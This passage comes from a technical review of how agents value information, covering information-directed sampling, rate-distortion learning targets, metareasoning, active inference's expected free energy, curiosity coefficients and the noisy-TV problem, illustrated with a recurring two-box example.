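The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", p(y) is how often the agent takes action y overall, and λ is now the reward the agent gives up per nat of information. The agent favours actions it usually takes, but departs from them more readily when the stakes are high or λ is low. If it gives up 3.15 per bit, the agent with the two boxes gathers enough information to be right 90% of the time. Doubling the prize raises this to almost 99%. If it would have to give up more than about 17 per bit, the agent doesn't look at all and always opens L.

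An agent usually cannot reach these minimums by encoding one problem at a time. With half a bit per problem, it could record the prize's location in every second problem and open L in the rest, which would make it right 80% of the time. To get close to 90% with the same number of bits, it would have to encode many problems together. Cover and Thomas (1991) point out in *Elements of Information Theory* that describing things jointly saves bits even when they are independent. For an agent facing one pair of boxes, R(D) is therefore a lower limit on the number of bits it needs.

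### Information-directed sampling

A learning agent often has to act to get information, and an informative action may earn less reward than another action would. Researchers study this conflict with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, or "arms", whose average rewards it does not know. They measure performance by regret, which is the reward the agent would have earned by always choosing the best arm minus the reward it earned.

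Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed that the agent should pay as little regret as possible for each bit. At every step it picks the probabilities π of choosing each arm so as to minimize the information ratio:

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

Δ(π) is the regret the agent expects on this step, and g(π) is its information gain about which arm is best. The goal therefore determines both the regret and which information counts.

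Suppose one of eight arms pays 1 and the other seven pay nothing. A ninth arm never pays more than 1/2, but the amount depends on which of the eight is the winner, so pulling it once identifies the winner. The agent pulls the ninth arm first because its information ratio is 0.23, compared with 1.41 for each of the others. Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, never pulls the ninth arm because that arm can't be the best. It has to try the eight candidates one by one.

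The ratio also limits how much regret can build up. If it never exceeds Ψ, the regret on a step with information gain g is at most √(Ψg). The agent cannot gain more information in total than its initial uncertainty about which arm is best, H(A*). Total regret is greatest when the gains are spread evenly over all T steps, which gives

Regret(T) ≤ √(Ψ · H(A*) · T)

An agent that is still losing reward must therefore be learning about the best arm, and it will eventually run out of things to learn. With K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Ψ is at most K/2 when information is measured in nats. For 10 arms and 1,000 steps, regret is at most about 107.

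Russo and Van Roy simulated that case, with arms that paid either 0 or 1. Information-directed sampling had an average regret of 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 51.0 for the knowledge gradient, which rates each arm by its myopic value of information. The knowledge gradient had almost no regret in its best runs, but more than 159 in the worst tenth. One pull often cannot change which arm looks best, so the method assigns no value to pulling and stops exploring, just as a myopic agent assigns no value to the first of two 60% tests.

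A modified knowledge gradient, which considers pulling the same arm many times, did about as well as information-directed sampling, at 18.4. In a second simulation, with normally distributed rewards, it did better, at 50.3 against 58.4 for an approximate version of information-directed sampling. However, the modified method has the advantage of knowing how many steps remain.

Information-directed sampling also avoids learning things that don't affect the choice of action. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can offer a customer any selection of its products. The customer picks their favourite from the selection, and the shop earns 1 if it is their first choice overall, 1/2 if it is their second, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. The shop earns the most by offering everything, which it can do without learning anything about the customer, and information-directed sampling always does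 this. But an agent with a large enough bonus for learning the customer's full ranking soon removes the favourite to discover the second choice, then removes that as well, and continues until the bonus no longer covers the lost earnings.

### Choosing a target that is good enough

In a problem with thousands of arms, even finding the best one may take more information than an agent can collect, though an arm that is nearly as good may turn up quickly. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, designed an agent that chooses its own learning target, meaning the thing it tries to find out. The agent looks for a target action Ã that minimizes

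I(E; Ã) + β · E[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²]

The first term is the number of bits of information about the environment E that the agent needs to identify the target. The second is the squared difference between the average reward of the best action and that of the target. The designer sets only β, which determines how heavily a shortfall in reward is weighted relative to a saving in bits. This is the rate-distortion problem again, with lost reward as the distortion.

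The agent solves it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two steps. First, the agent calculates q(a), the average probability that action a is the target across the environments it considers possible. Then, for each environment e, it resets the probability of each action:

p(a|e) ∝ q(a) exp(−β d(a, e))

where d(a, e) is the squared shortfall of action a in environment e. This has the same form as the inattentive agent's strategy. Actions that do fairly well in many environments have a high q, so they tend to displace actions that are excellent in only a few. The agent repeats the whole calculation at every step of the bandit problem, using samples from its current beliefs, so its target changes as it learns.

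Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the agent's regret over T steps is at most

2√(Γ · T · I(E; Ã)) + 2Tε

where Γ is a limit on the information ratio and ε measures how far the target falls short of the best action. The cost of learning grows with the square root of time, while the shortfall adds up at a constant rate. An easy target is therefore most useful when time is short, and the proof sets β in proportion to T. At the other extreme, an agent that tolerates any shortfall needs no information. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the guarantee is then empty.

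In the experiments, the agent used Thompson sampling to pursue its target in bandits with up to 250 arms. With β near zero it chose almost at random, and with a very high β it behaved like ordinary Thompson sampling. At many settings in between, it settled on a good arm sooner than it could have found the best one. At some settings, it found even the best arm sooner than ordinary Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy attribute this to targets that require fewer bits but allow so little shortfall that the agent still ends up with the best arm.

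A second paper, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), combined these targets with information-directed sampling and tested the result on bandits with 50 arms. The new method had slightly lower regret than information-directed sampling aimed at the best arm when rewards were 0 or 1, but no advantage when rewards were normally distributed. So for an agent that already explored efficiently, choosing its own target did little to speed up the search for the best arm. The targets still needed fewer bits than a simple hand-written rule, "take the first arm within a set distance of the best", to reach the same performance. The paper leaves open how to compute such targets efficiently when actions have delayed consequences.

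A learning target can also be too narrow for the method an agent uses to pursue it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an "informative bandit" with one action that earns nothing but reveals useful information. An agent that aimed to learn only the values of actions failed to use this one. To save computation, it estimated information gain from its uncertainty about each action's value, and it had no uncertainty about this action, whose value was known to be zero. An agent with a broader target, which included both what it would observe and what it would earn, learned to use the revealing action.

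### The value of computation

Limited capacity restricts thinking as well as observation. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action and extended the value of information to it. A computation's value is the expected gain in utility from choosing an act after the computation rather than now, minus the utility lost to the time it takes.

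Suppose the agent with the two boxes holds a coded note that names the right one. A rough decoding takes two minutes and is right 90% of the time. A full decoding takes five minutes and is always right. Each minute costs 1. The rough decoding raises the agent's expected winnings by 3, for a net value of 3 − 2 = 1, and the full decoding raises them by 4, for a net value of 4 − 5 = −1. After the rough decoding, certainty would add at most 1.43 to expected winnings, which is less than the cost of the three more minutes needed to get it, so the agent should stop there.

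The concept of value of computation applies to agents that, unlike an ideal reasoner, change their estimates as they think. Such an agent has to predict how much a calculation is likely to change its estimates, for instance based on how much similar calculations changed them in the past. Russell and Wefald applied the idea to game-playing programs, where looking further down a line of play is worthwhile only if it might change the program's next move.

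Choosing what to compute itself takes computation. To reduce this, Russell and Wefald rated each calculation as though the agent would act immediately afterwards. This approximation can cause the same mistakes as the myopic value of information.

### Information that a model loses

All these methods save capacity by ignoring what the current goal does not require, which becomes a problem if the goal changes. Suppose the customer's favourite product sells out and the shop has to choose a single substitute to send by post. The agent that always offered everything has learned only the favourite, so it has to guess, whereas the agent that gave up sales to learn the full ranking can pick the best substitute. If somebody offers the agent with the two boxes 10 for naming the pattern on the display, it has one chance in eight of being right, and more thinking cannot recover a pattern it never took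 in. Its record with the boxes would not have revealed this gap, because ignoring the pattern never reduced its reward.

A learned model can also lose information that its current goal does require. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. They trained the network on 96,000 frames of expert driving. As the car drives, the network updates its internal state with each camera image, producing what is called a posterior state. To plan, the network predicts up to 15 steps ahead without new images, and these predictions are called prior states. The planner compares hundreds of predicted sequences and uses only the prior states.

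The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect obstacles from posterior states. They then tested it on the posterior state and each imagined step in 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a random obstacle scene above a random clear one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. The gap between the probe's average outputs for the two kinds of scene shrank by 57%. The network's state encoded the obstacle when it had an image, but much of that information was lost in the predictions used to choose a route.

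When the simulator supplied the obstacles' coordinates, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 drives. On one of those routes, the researchers removed the coordinates and every mechanism that helped the car steer around obstacles, and it avoided none of 9 obstacles. Because they removed all these aids at once, the failure can't be attributed to the fading signal alone.

The probe results also have a weakness, because the probe learned from posterior states and may work less well on imagined ones, even if they still contain the information. Kwon and colleagues reply that a fixed mismatch would cause one drop at the first step, whereas the AUC kept falling. But the mismatch might grow as the imagined states drift further from real ones. A probe trained on imagined states would help settle this, and the researchers name it as the next test. They also studied only one trained network, on three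 routes with stationary obstacles.

The planner gave a bonus to imagined futures on which five prediction networks disagreed, because disagreement is a common proxy for how much an agent could learn. But this bonus did little to flag the problem, because the disagreement distinguished obstacle scenes from clear ones barely better than chance (AUC 0.52). The five networks lost track of the obstacle in much the same way, so their predictions continued to agree.

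## Epistemic value in active inference

The driving planner's disagreement bonus rewarded expected learning for its own sake, in addition to any benefit the learning had for the drive. Active inference makes this kind of reward part of the agent's objective. The theory grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the free energy principle, which holds, roughly, that everything a cognitive agent does amounts to minimising free energy, a measure of how badly the agent's model of the world fits what it observes.

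### From free energy to expected free energy

In perception, the agent already has an observation o and adjusts its belief Q(s) about the hidden state to minimise

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

where E is the average under Q. F is lowest when Q is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. At that point it equals −ln P(o), which is large when the model made the observation improbable.

A planning agent has no observation yet. It therefore averages over the observations it predicts for each plan a, and it compares those predictions with a model of what it wants:

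G(a) = E[ln Q(s|a) − ln P̃(o, s)]

The agent favours plans with low expected free energy, in which the term P̃ represents the agent's preferences. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) treat preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, so the agent plans as though it expected to get what it prefers.

The most common version puts the preferences on observations and takes the rest of P̃ from the agent's own beliefs, so that P̃(o, s) = P̃(o) Q(s|o, a). Substituting this into G gives

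G(a) = −E[ln P̃(o)] − E[ln Q(s|o, a) − ln Q(s|a)]

The first average, E[ln P̃(o)], is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. The second average is the epistemic value, which compares the belief the agent would hold after each observation with the belief it would hold without one. It equals the information gain defined earlier, measured in nats. Minimising G therefore means maximising the sum of the two values.

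The same quantity divides in another way. Information gain is also the unpredictability of the observation minus the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the state:

information gain = H[Q(o|a)] − E[H[P(o|s)]]

Putting this into G and collecting terms gives

G(a) = KL[Q(o|a) ‖ P̃(o)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The first term is the risk, the mismatch between what the agent expects to observe and what it prefers to observe. The second is the ambiguity, the noise in the observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. An agent that minimises the sum of risk and ambiguity makes the same choices as one that maximises the sum of pragmatic and epistemic value, because the two sums differ only in sign.

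Some versions add a term, often called novelty, for information about the model's fixed parameters, such as a sensor's reliability. Friston and colleagues also add a term for information about which of several candidate models is right.

### Where the goal enters

An agent's goal affects its expected free energy through both the preference distribution and the list of hidden states. The list matters because epistemic value includes only information about quantities in the model. The goal's effect on the list is easy to miss, since the list looks like a description of the world.

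In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which hidden quantities an agent should learn about as a design decision. Their agent chooses experiments by weighing information about a selected quantity against the expected shortfall in the outcome. They recommend selecting quantities whose values can change what the agent should do. Under this approach, several existing methods for optimisation and experimental design differ only in which quantity they select.

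In the two-box example, the prize of 10 is again in L with probability 0.6, and the agent may take one look before it opens a box. Let its preferences be proportional to exp(λ × reward), where λ sets how strongly it prefers reward. The pragmatic value of a plan is then λ times its expected reward, minus a constant that is the same for every plan. If the model includes the display's pattern, the display yields ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information. The 90% test yields 0.36 nats, and opening either box reveals whatever the agent still doesn't know about the prize.

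The result depends on how the agent plans. In the original form of active inference, the agent evaluates a fixed sequence of actions and ignores the fact that observations will change its beliefs along the way. It therefore expects to open L whatever the test indicates. A later form, which Friston and others call sophisticated inference, takes future belief updates into account. These are the scores (the expected free energy with its sign reversed and the constant left out):

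| Planning | Pattern in the model? | Display | 90% test | Look chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores future updates | Yes | 6λ + 2.75 | 6λ + 1.03 | Display, at every λ |
| Includes future updates | Yes | 6λ + 2.75 | 9λ + 0.67 | Test, if λ exceeds 0.69 |
| Ignores future updates | No | 6λ + 0.67 | 6λ + 1.03 | Test, at every λ |
| Includes future updates | No | 6λ + 0.67 | 9λ + 0.67 | Test, at every λ above 0 |

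An agent that ignores future belief updates expects the test to add no reward, because it does not anticipate that the result could change its choice. Raising λ adds the same amount to both scores, so the display always scores 1.72 nats higher. This agent also counts some information twice: it credits the test with 0.36 nats about the prize, then credits opening the box with the full 0.67 nats, as if the test had provided no information.

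An agent that includes future updates avoids both mistakes. The test and the opened box together can reveal only 0.67 nats about the prize, so the display leads on information by its full ln 8. But the test adds 3 to the agent's expected winnings, which is worth 3λ. Since ln 8 is 3 ln 2, the agent chooses the test when λ is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69 per unit of reward.

Setting λ = ln 2 gives the agent a strong preference, because the preference distribution then makes a box with the prize 1,024 times as probable as an empty one. A display with 64 patterns would double the required λ and raise this ratio to about a million. A large enough source of irrelevant information can distract an agent however strongly it prefers the prize.

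Removing the pattern from the model solves the problem, as the division into risk and ambiguity shows. There are ten possible results (eight patterns and two test readings), all equally preferred because none brings a reward. With the pattern in the model, the display has a risk of 0.22 and no ambiguity, while the test has a risk of 1.62 and an ambiguity of 0.33. Without it, the agent treats the patterns as noise, so the 2.08 nats that attracted it to the display become ambiguity. The display's total rises to 2.30, and the agent chooses the test, whose total is 1.95. For this solution, the designer must already know that the pattern is irrelevant.

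In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove a similar general result. They consider an agent that groups detailed states of the world into a few abstract ones and learns which detailed states each abstract state produces. If the agent is curious about this mapping, it can prefer a worse action merely because that action yields many distinct observations. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as long as there are slightly more than twice as many detailed states as rounds. A designer might easily make the agent curious about this mapping, since the agent needs it to interpret what it sees.

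### How close the agent comes to the best policy

Even without the irrelevant pattern, epistemic value differs from the value of information. Suppose the agent must now pay for each look and ignores future updates. It will pay up to 0.36/λ for the 90% test, which is worth 3, so the two amounts match when λ is 0.118. But at that setting, it would also pay up to 5.68 for a perfect test, which is worth only 4, and up to 0.16 for the 60% test, which is worth nothing. No single λ makes the agent value all three tests correctly.

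Wei asks how much reward an agent loses by relying on this approximation. He first treats the agent's belief as the state of a new decision problem, a belief MDP, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new belief. This lets him compare active inference directly with the ordinary POMDP. The active inference agent differs in that its reward includes information gain and its planned beliefs are "open-loop", meaning that it predicts how the world will change but not what it will see.

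This leads to a comparison of three agents. The best possible agent plans for reward and takes future observations into account. A naive agent plans for the same reward as if it would never observe anything again. The active inference agent also ignores future observations when planning, but adds information gain to the reward. All three update their beliefs when they act, so they differ only in how they plan. The gap between the best agent and the naive one is a multi-step version of Howard's value of information.

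Wei first limits how much the naive agent can miss at each step. The advantage of foreseeing an observation is never negative and is at most

R_max/(1 − γ) · √(2 IG)

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, γ is the discount factor and IG is the information gain. Observations that carry little information therefore cannot be worth much. The active inference agent's bonus partly makes up for what its planning ignores, and this gives Wei's main result, a pair of limits on lost reward:

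naive agent's loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γR_max/(1 − γ)² · ε_IG

active inference agent's loss ≤ the same amount − (C + 1)/(1 − γ) · ε_IG

Here ε_IG is the average information gain per step under the best policy. C limits how much more often the other agents reach any belief than the best agent does, and ε measures how poor the best agent's choices are by the naive agent's standards.

The proof needs several assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough that, on average under the best policy, an observation improves the pragmatic value by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. The active inference agent's ε must also be no larger than the naive agent's. Wei considers this reasonable because the bonus encourages the agent to seek information, as the best agent does. But the assumption about ε takes for granted part of what the comparison is meant to establish.

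The most demanding assumption is that the agent gains at least 2 nats of information at every step. Wei needs it because √(2x) is no greater than x only when x is at least 2, and this lets him subtract the bonus from the limit directly. Two nats are enough to narrow about seven equally likely possibilities down to one. Learning about the prize can't meet the condition, since the agent's entire uncertainty about the boxes is 0.67 nats. The display, at 2.08 nats, barely meets it. If the hidden state never changes, an agent distinguishing among a thousand equally likely possibilities starts with 6.9 nats of uncertainty and could meet the condition for at most three steps. Wei calls the assumption conservative and notes that in many problems the agent soon knows the state, after which the three agents behave almost alike.

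The improvement can also be slight. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 10 after multiplying by λ, the subtracted amount is about 0.1% of the term before it.

The theorem only sets an upper bound on each agent's loss, and a smaller bound does not prove a smaller loss, because either agent may do much better than its bound. In the two-box problem with the pattern in the model, the naive agent expects 6 from either look and has no reason to prefer one. If it chooses at random, it takes the test half the time and earns 7.5 on average. The active inference agent always chooses the display and earns 6. Adding epistemic value to blind planning can therefore make an agent perform worse. This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumptions fail here.

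In sophisticated inference, the agent foresees its own belief updates, so the bonus for information no longer compensates for anything and, as Wei points out, can pull the agent away from its task. In a POMDP, the best achievable reward is convex in the belief, like the V in the two-box problem, so certainty is generally good. Information gain is concave, since an agent can learn most when it is least certain, and the bonus can therefore favor uncertainty. Suppose the preference distribution makes a full box three times as probable as an empty one. Opening a box has an expected free energy of 0 when the agent is 75% sure of finding the prize and 0.29 when it is certain. Because the agent minimizes expected free energy, this step considered alone favors being unsure over being certain.

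### Whether curiosity follows from first principles

Proponents present epistemic value as a consequence of the theory rather than a useful addition to it. Friston and colleagues call active inference a "first principles approach" and say that the form of expected free energy comes from the free energy principle itself. The traditional argument is that if agents minimise free energy, they must expect to go on doing so, and since the future is uncertain, they must choose the plans with the lowest *expected* free energy.

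Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the argument up to its last step. They deny that G is what one gets by extending free energy into the future. In perception, free energy compares the model with the belief the agent holds *after* an observation. Keeping that feature and averaging over future observations gives what they call the free energy of the future:

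FEF(a) = E[ln Q(s|o, a) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy (G) uses Q(s|a), the belief before the observation, where the free energy of the future (FEF) uses Q(s|o, a), the belief after it. The two differ by exactly the information gain (IG), so G = FEF − IG. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is there "by construction". They also show that FEF is an upper limit on how far the agent's expected observations will fall short of its preferences, just as ordinary free energy is an upper limit on surprise. G is normally below this shortfall, and seeking information pushes G further below it.

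They also argue that an agent minimising FEF would avoid information, because one way of writing FEF contains information gain as a penalty. This conclusion depends on how one divides the preference model. If preferences apply to observations alone, as above, adding the information gain back to G leaves only the pragmatic term, so an agent minimising FEF neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake. Their main point stands on either reading, because extending free energy into the future does not by itself produce curiosity.

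One reply derives expected free energy from physics instead. Friston and colleagues refer to a "path integral" formulation, which describes the probable trajectories of systems that persist over time. Wei observes that this derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody has settled whether real environments satisfy this assumption. Millidge and colleagues object that a related derivation, based on the steady states of physical systems, starts from a different free energy, which itself needs a justification.

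Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) reply in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* by showing that minimising ordinary free energy does produce expected free energy if certain "epistemic priors" are added to the model. One prior favours plans that leave future states open, another favours states that produce predictable observations, and a third favours observations that teach the agent about the model's parameters. The total free energy then equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a penalty for departing from its prior beliefs. In a maze where a cue reveals which arm holds the reward, these priors were enough to make the agent seek information.

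The proof shows that a single process of inference can handle both perception and curious planning, which is useful for building such agents, but it does not show that an agent must be curious. The researchers chose each prior to supply a term that ordinary free energy lacks. These priors also depend on the beliefs the agent is inferring, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. Someone who doubts that curiosity follows from the free energy principle could ask why an agent should have these priors.

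Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement that measures how far the predicted future diverges from the desired one. It keeps the epistemic term and has a clear meaning, but it equals expected free energy without the ambiguity term, so it does not penalise noise. In the two-box problem, an agent that ignores future updates therefore prefers the display, which scores 0.22, to the test, which scores 1.62 (lower is better). These scores stay the same when the pattern is removed from the model, although removing it fixed the problem for the original agent.

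Similar-looking formulas can thus lead to very different behaviour. Wei finds that if Q describes whole trajectories of states instead of each step separately, minimising expected free energy leads an agent to plan as if it will see the true state at the next step, so it never looks for information. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) tested five definitions of expected free energy in neural-network agents on a task with images of simple shapes. Only the agents that maximised reward solved it. One agent that minimised expected free energy apparently kept moving down and became expert at predicting the result. Its epistemic term rewarded a small difference between what it predicted and what it then perceived, while information gain rewards a large one. Champion and colleagues left open which formulation is right for such agents. Nuijten and colleagues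 have since run their version on an 8×8 grid world with a key and a locked door, which they say earlier active inference methods that store every state in a table cannot handle.

The dispute over derivation matters in practice because, if the theory fixed the form of the objective, it might also fix how much reward a nat of information is worth. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the core theory leaves this exchange rate unspecified, so somebody has to set it.

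### How much curiosity is enough

Recent work therefore studies the exchange rate itself, usually written as a curiosity coefficient β. This coefficient corresponds to 1/λ and is the amount of reward the agent will give up for one nat of information. In the two-box problem, when the model contains the pattern, an agent that includes future updates chooses correctly only if β is below 1.44.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, look for a lower limit. Their agent repeatedly chooses a query x to maximise

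β · I(x) − E[h(x)]

where I(x) is the expected information about a hidden quantity and h is a penalty that estimates how far the outcome falls short. They call curiosity sufficient if, at every step,

β ≥ minₓ E[h(x)] / I(x)

In words, at least one available query must offer information worth its expected penalty. When this holds, they prove two guarantees.

The first guarantee concerns learning. If the agent's initial uncertainty H₀ is finite and its queries distinguish the truth from the alternatives by an average margin of at least A, then βH₀/(Aε) steps are enough to bring the expected probability of false hypotheses down to ε. The proof establishes this for the average over those steps, and so for at least one of them, but not necessarily for the last. The second guarantee limits total regret when the unknown function is reasonably smooth. This limit increases with β and with every error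 in the penalty h, so an agent that misjudges what counts as a good outcome accumulates regret even if it is suitably curious.

The box example shows how conservative these conditions are. Suppose the agent can only open boxes, not look first. Opening L has an expected penalty of 4 and reveals 0.67 nats, so sufficient curiosity requires a β of at least 5.94. Yet an agent with no curiosity would open L and learn where the prize is. If the prize is in L, the formula gives 40 openings to bring the error down to 1%, when one is enough. If the prize is in R, the guarantee does not apply, because its margin A compares penalties and requires the false hypotheses to predict a worse outcome than the true one. Here the false hypothesis predicted a better outcome. Tests with no penalty also fail this condition, however accurate they are, because their penalty is the same wherever the prize is. Li and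 colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary, and that the guarantees can weaken when the model is wrong or the agent sees only part of the state.

Their experiments are small but agree with the theory's main prediction, that curiosity helps up to a point. In a simple optimisation problem, they tried β at 0.3, 1, 3 and 6, and 0.3 gave the least regret. In simulations of sensors tracking a chemical plume, the best β was larger when the readings were only weakly related to what the agent wanted to know, because each reading then carried fewer nats of information. Raising β further made the estimates worse again.

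Kandemir and Çelikok reach a less favourable conclusion for a fixed β. Their agent repeatedly plays through a task with a fixed reward and must learn how its actions change the state. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, but the bonus for the information still to be gained shrinks in proportion to 1/N. After 100 tries, the error has fallen to about a tenth and the bonus to about a hundredth. The bonus soon becomes too small to make up for an unlucky underestimate. With some constant probability, the agent then permanently stops choosing the best action, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

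Kandemir and Çelikok's negative result is compatible with the guarantee of sufficient curiosity because the result applies to an agent whose β does not grow with the length of the run. Li and colleagues' lower limit on β divides by the information available, so the limit rises as information runs out unless the expected penalty falls as fast.

As a correction, they also propose using the square root of the information gain. The bonus then shrinks at the same rate as the error, and regret grows only with the square root of time. But this guarantee is no better than for methods that count how often the agent has tried each action. Information gain has an advantage when someone chooses new goals after seeing what the agent has learned. A method that explores only as far as its current goal requires can get stuck on a new goal designed to exploit the gaps in what the agent has learned, whereas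 information about how the world works is useful for any goal. Information gain has the same advantage when the agent sets its own goals based on its experience.

Since the right β changes as an agent learns, *Pragmatic Curiosity* adjusts it at every step. Leaving out small constants and upper and lower limits, the rule is

β = k · (U − U*)/(U₀ − U*) · Q[E[h(x)]/I(x)]

The last factor is a chosen quantile of the penalty-to-information ratio across the available queries. It makes β large enough for information to compete with the penalties. The fraction before it is the share of the initial uncertainty U₀ that remains above a target level U*, so curiosity decreases as the agent learns what it needs. The designer still sets the quantile, the target and k.

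The researchers tested this rule on three simulated monitoring problems in which an agent chose where to place sensors before deciding how to respond. The best fixed β was 0.1 when the agent had to locate a source, 0 when errors were worse in some places than in others, and 5 when it had to choose which of several suspected sources to repair. Across the settings they tried, the adaptive rule came within 5% of the best result 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a fixed β. On the repair problem, however, a high fixed β did best.

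In all three problems, the agent's score already included the myopic value of information. The best β in the second problem was zero, so rewarding information for its own sake added nothing there. In the repair problem, by contrast, the agent had to keep investigating weak sources that it initially thought improbable. A myopic value can leave out the benefit of such a sequence, just as it left out the benefit of taking the 60% test twice, and a bonus for information can make up for this.

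### When every plan is equally informative

The choice of β makes no difference in linear-Gaussian models, a widely used class. In these models, the state changes in proportion to its previous value and the agent's action, and a sensor's reading is proportional to the state, with normally distributed noise in both. Engineers use them to track aircraft and steer vehicles, usually with an estimator called the Kalman filter. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that epistemic value cannot guide an agent's choices in these models, and *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) builds on their proof.

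With a single state variable and a sensor that reads it directly, the information gain is

½ ln(1 + Σ/R)

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. The predicted position does not appear. An action that simply adds to the state moves the prediction but leaves both variances unchanged, so every plan yields the same number of nats. The agent still learns from its observations, but it cannot learn more by acting differently. Its epistemic value is a constant, and only its preferences distinguish one plan from another.

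Corva restores the difference with a small change, making the sensor's noise depend on the state, as when a sign is harder to read from further away. In his example, the noise variance is 1 + x² at position x, and the agent's prediction has a variance of 2. If the agent stays at 0, the noise variance is 1 and the observation yields 0.55 nats. If it moves to 2, the noise variance is 5 and the observation yields 0.17 nats. The agent therefore has an epistemic reason to stay where its sensor works well.

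For a single sensor reading, the result requires only that the noise is never zero, that it changes continuously with the state, and that the agent can reach states where the noise differs. With several readings at once, the total information must also differ between those states. One sensor might become more accurate while another becomes less accurate by exactly enough to keep the total the same. The agent could then choose what to learn about, but epistemic value would give it no reason to prefer either choice, even if only one sensor measured something relevant to its goal.

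The theorem concerns an agent that approximates its belief by a normal distribution and takes the noise level from its best guess of the state. Corva leaves open whether an agent with exact beliefs would show the same effect on its uncertainty. Koudahl and colleagues had already identified another exception, in which actions change how the state evolves instead of just adding to it. In both cases, the agent's actions affect its future uncertainty as well as its position.

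## Curiosity without a task

An active inference agent that prefers every observation equally is guided only by epistemic value. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, have built similar agents since the early 1990s, usually with simpler formulas than expected free energy. These agents pursue an intrinsic reward, and when that reward does not depend on any task, they show undirected curiosity.

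Many agents do have a task, and their designers add an intrinsic reward to help with it:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

Here β is again a curiosity coefficient. Adding the curiosity term is useful because many tasks give no reward until the agent has done almost everything right. If the only reward is at the exit of a large maze, an agent that moves at random may never find it.

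### Four ways to reward curiosity

The oldest method rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and it receives more reward when the prediction is worse. The error can be measured as the squared distance between the prediction and the observation, or as surprisal, −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability the model gave to the observation o. Models usually predict badly where they have had little training data, so the reward leads the agent to unfamiliar places.

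But predictions can be bad for other reasons. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides the expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is randomness in the world. Bias is the error that would remain if the model's predictions were averaged over many possible training sets. Variance is the error that comes from having learned from one limited set. More experience would reduce only the variance, but the agent observes only the total error.

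Novelty methods reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. In a small maze, the agent can count its visits to each state. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so larger environments need a substitute for counting. In random network distillation, the agent trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose random weights never change. The copy is accurate for images like those the agent has already seen, so a large error indicates that an image is new. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that an endless supply of useless new images would hold the agent's attention, and that the agent could neglect a place where something new happens between familiar-looking states.

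Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. Computing it requires a probability distribution over possible models, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large neural networks. A simpler method is to train several networks and reward disagreement among their predictions, as the driving planner did. Noise should not cause lasting disagreement, because networks trained on the same random outcomes all learn to predict the average. But disagreement may also shrink for reasons other than accurate learning. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes a system in which the networks shared training targets and their disagreement shrank to about 10⁻⁷. The system had to reward rarely tried actions instead.

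Learning-progress methods reward an agent when its prediction error falls. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 1991, soon after researchers noticed that agents that pursued error itself could get stuck on randomness. The fall is hard to measure because the agent sees one error at a time, and each may be large or small by chance.

### The noisy TV

An agent that seeks out prediction error can stay forever in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it never learns to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

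In the two-box problem, the display may or may not act as a noisy TV. Suppose the agent can look as often as it likes. If the display is fixed, the agent is uncertain about the pattern only until its first look. If the display draws one of the eight patterns afresh every time, each look is as unpredictable as the last. These are the expected rewards in bits, with surprisal as the measure of error:

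| Look | Prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed display, first look | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed display, later looks | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawn display, every look | 3 | 0 |
| 90% test, first time | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 90% test, once the agent knows where the prize is | 0.47 | 0 |

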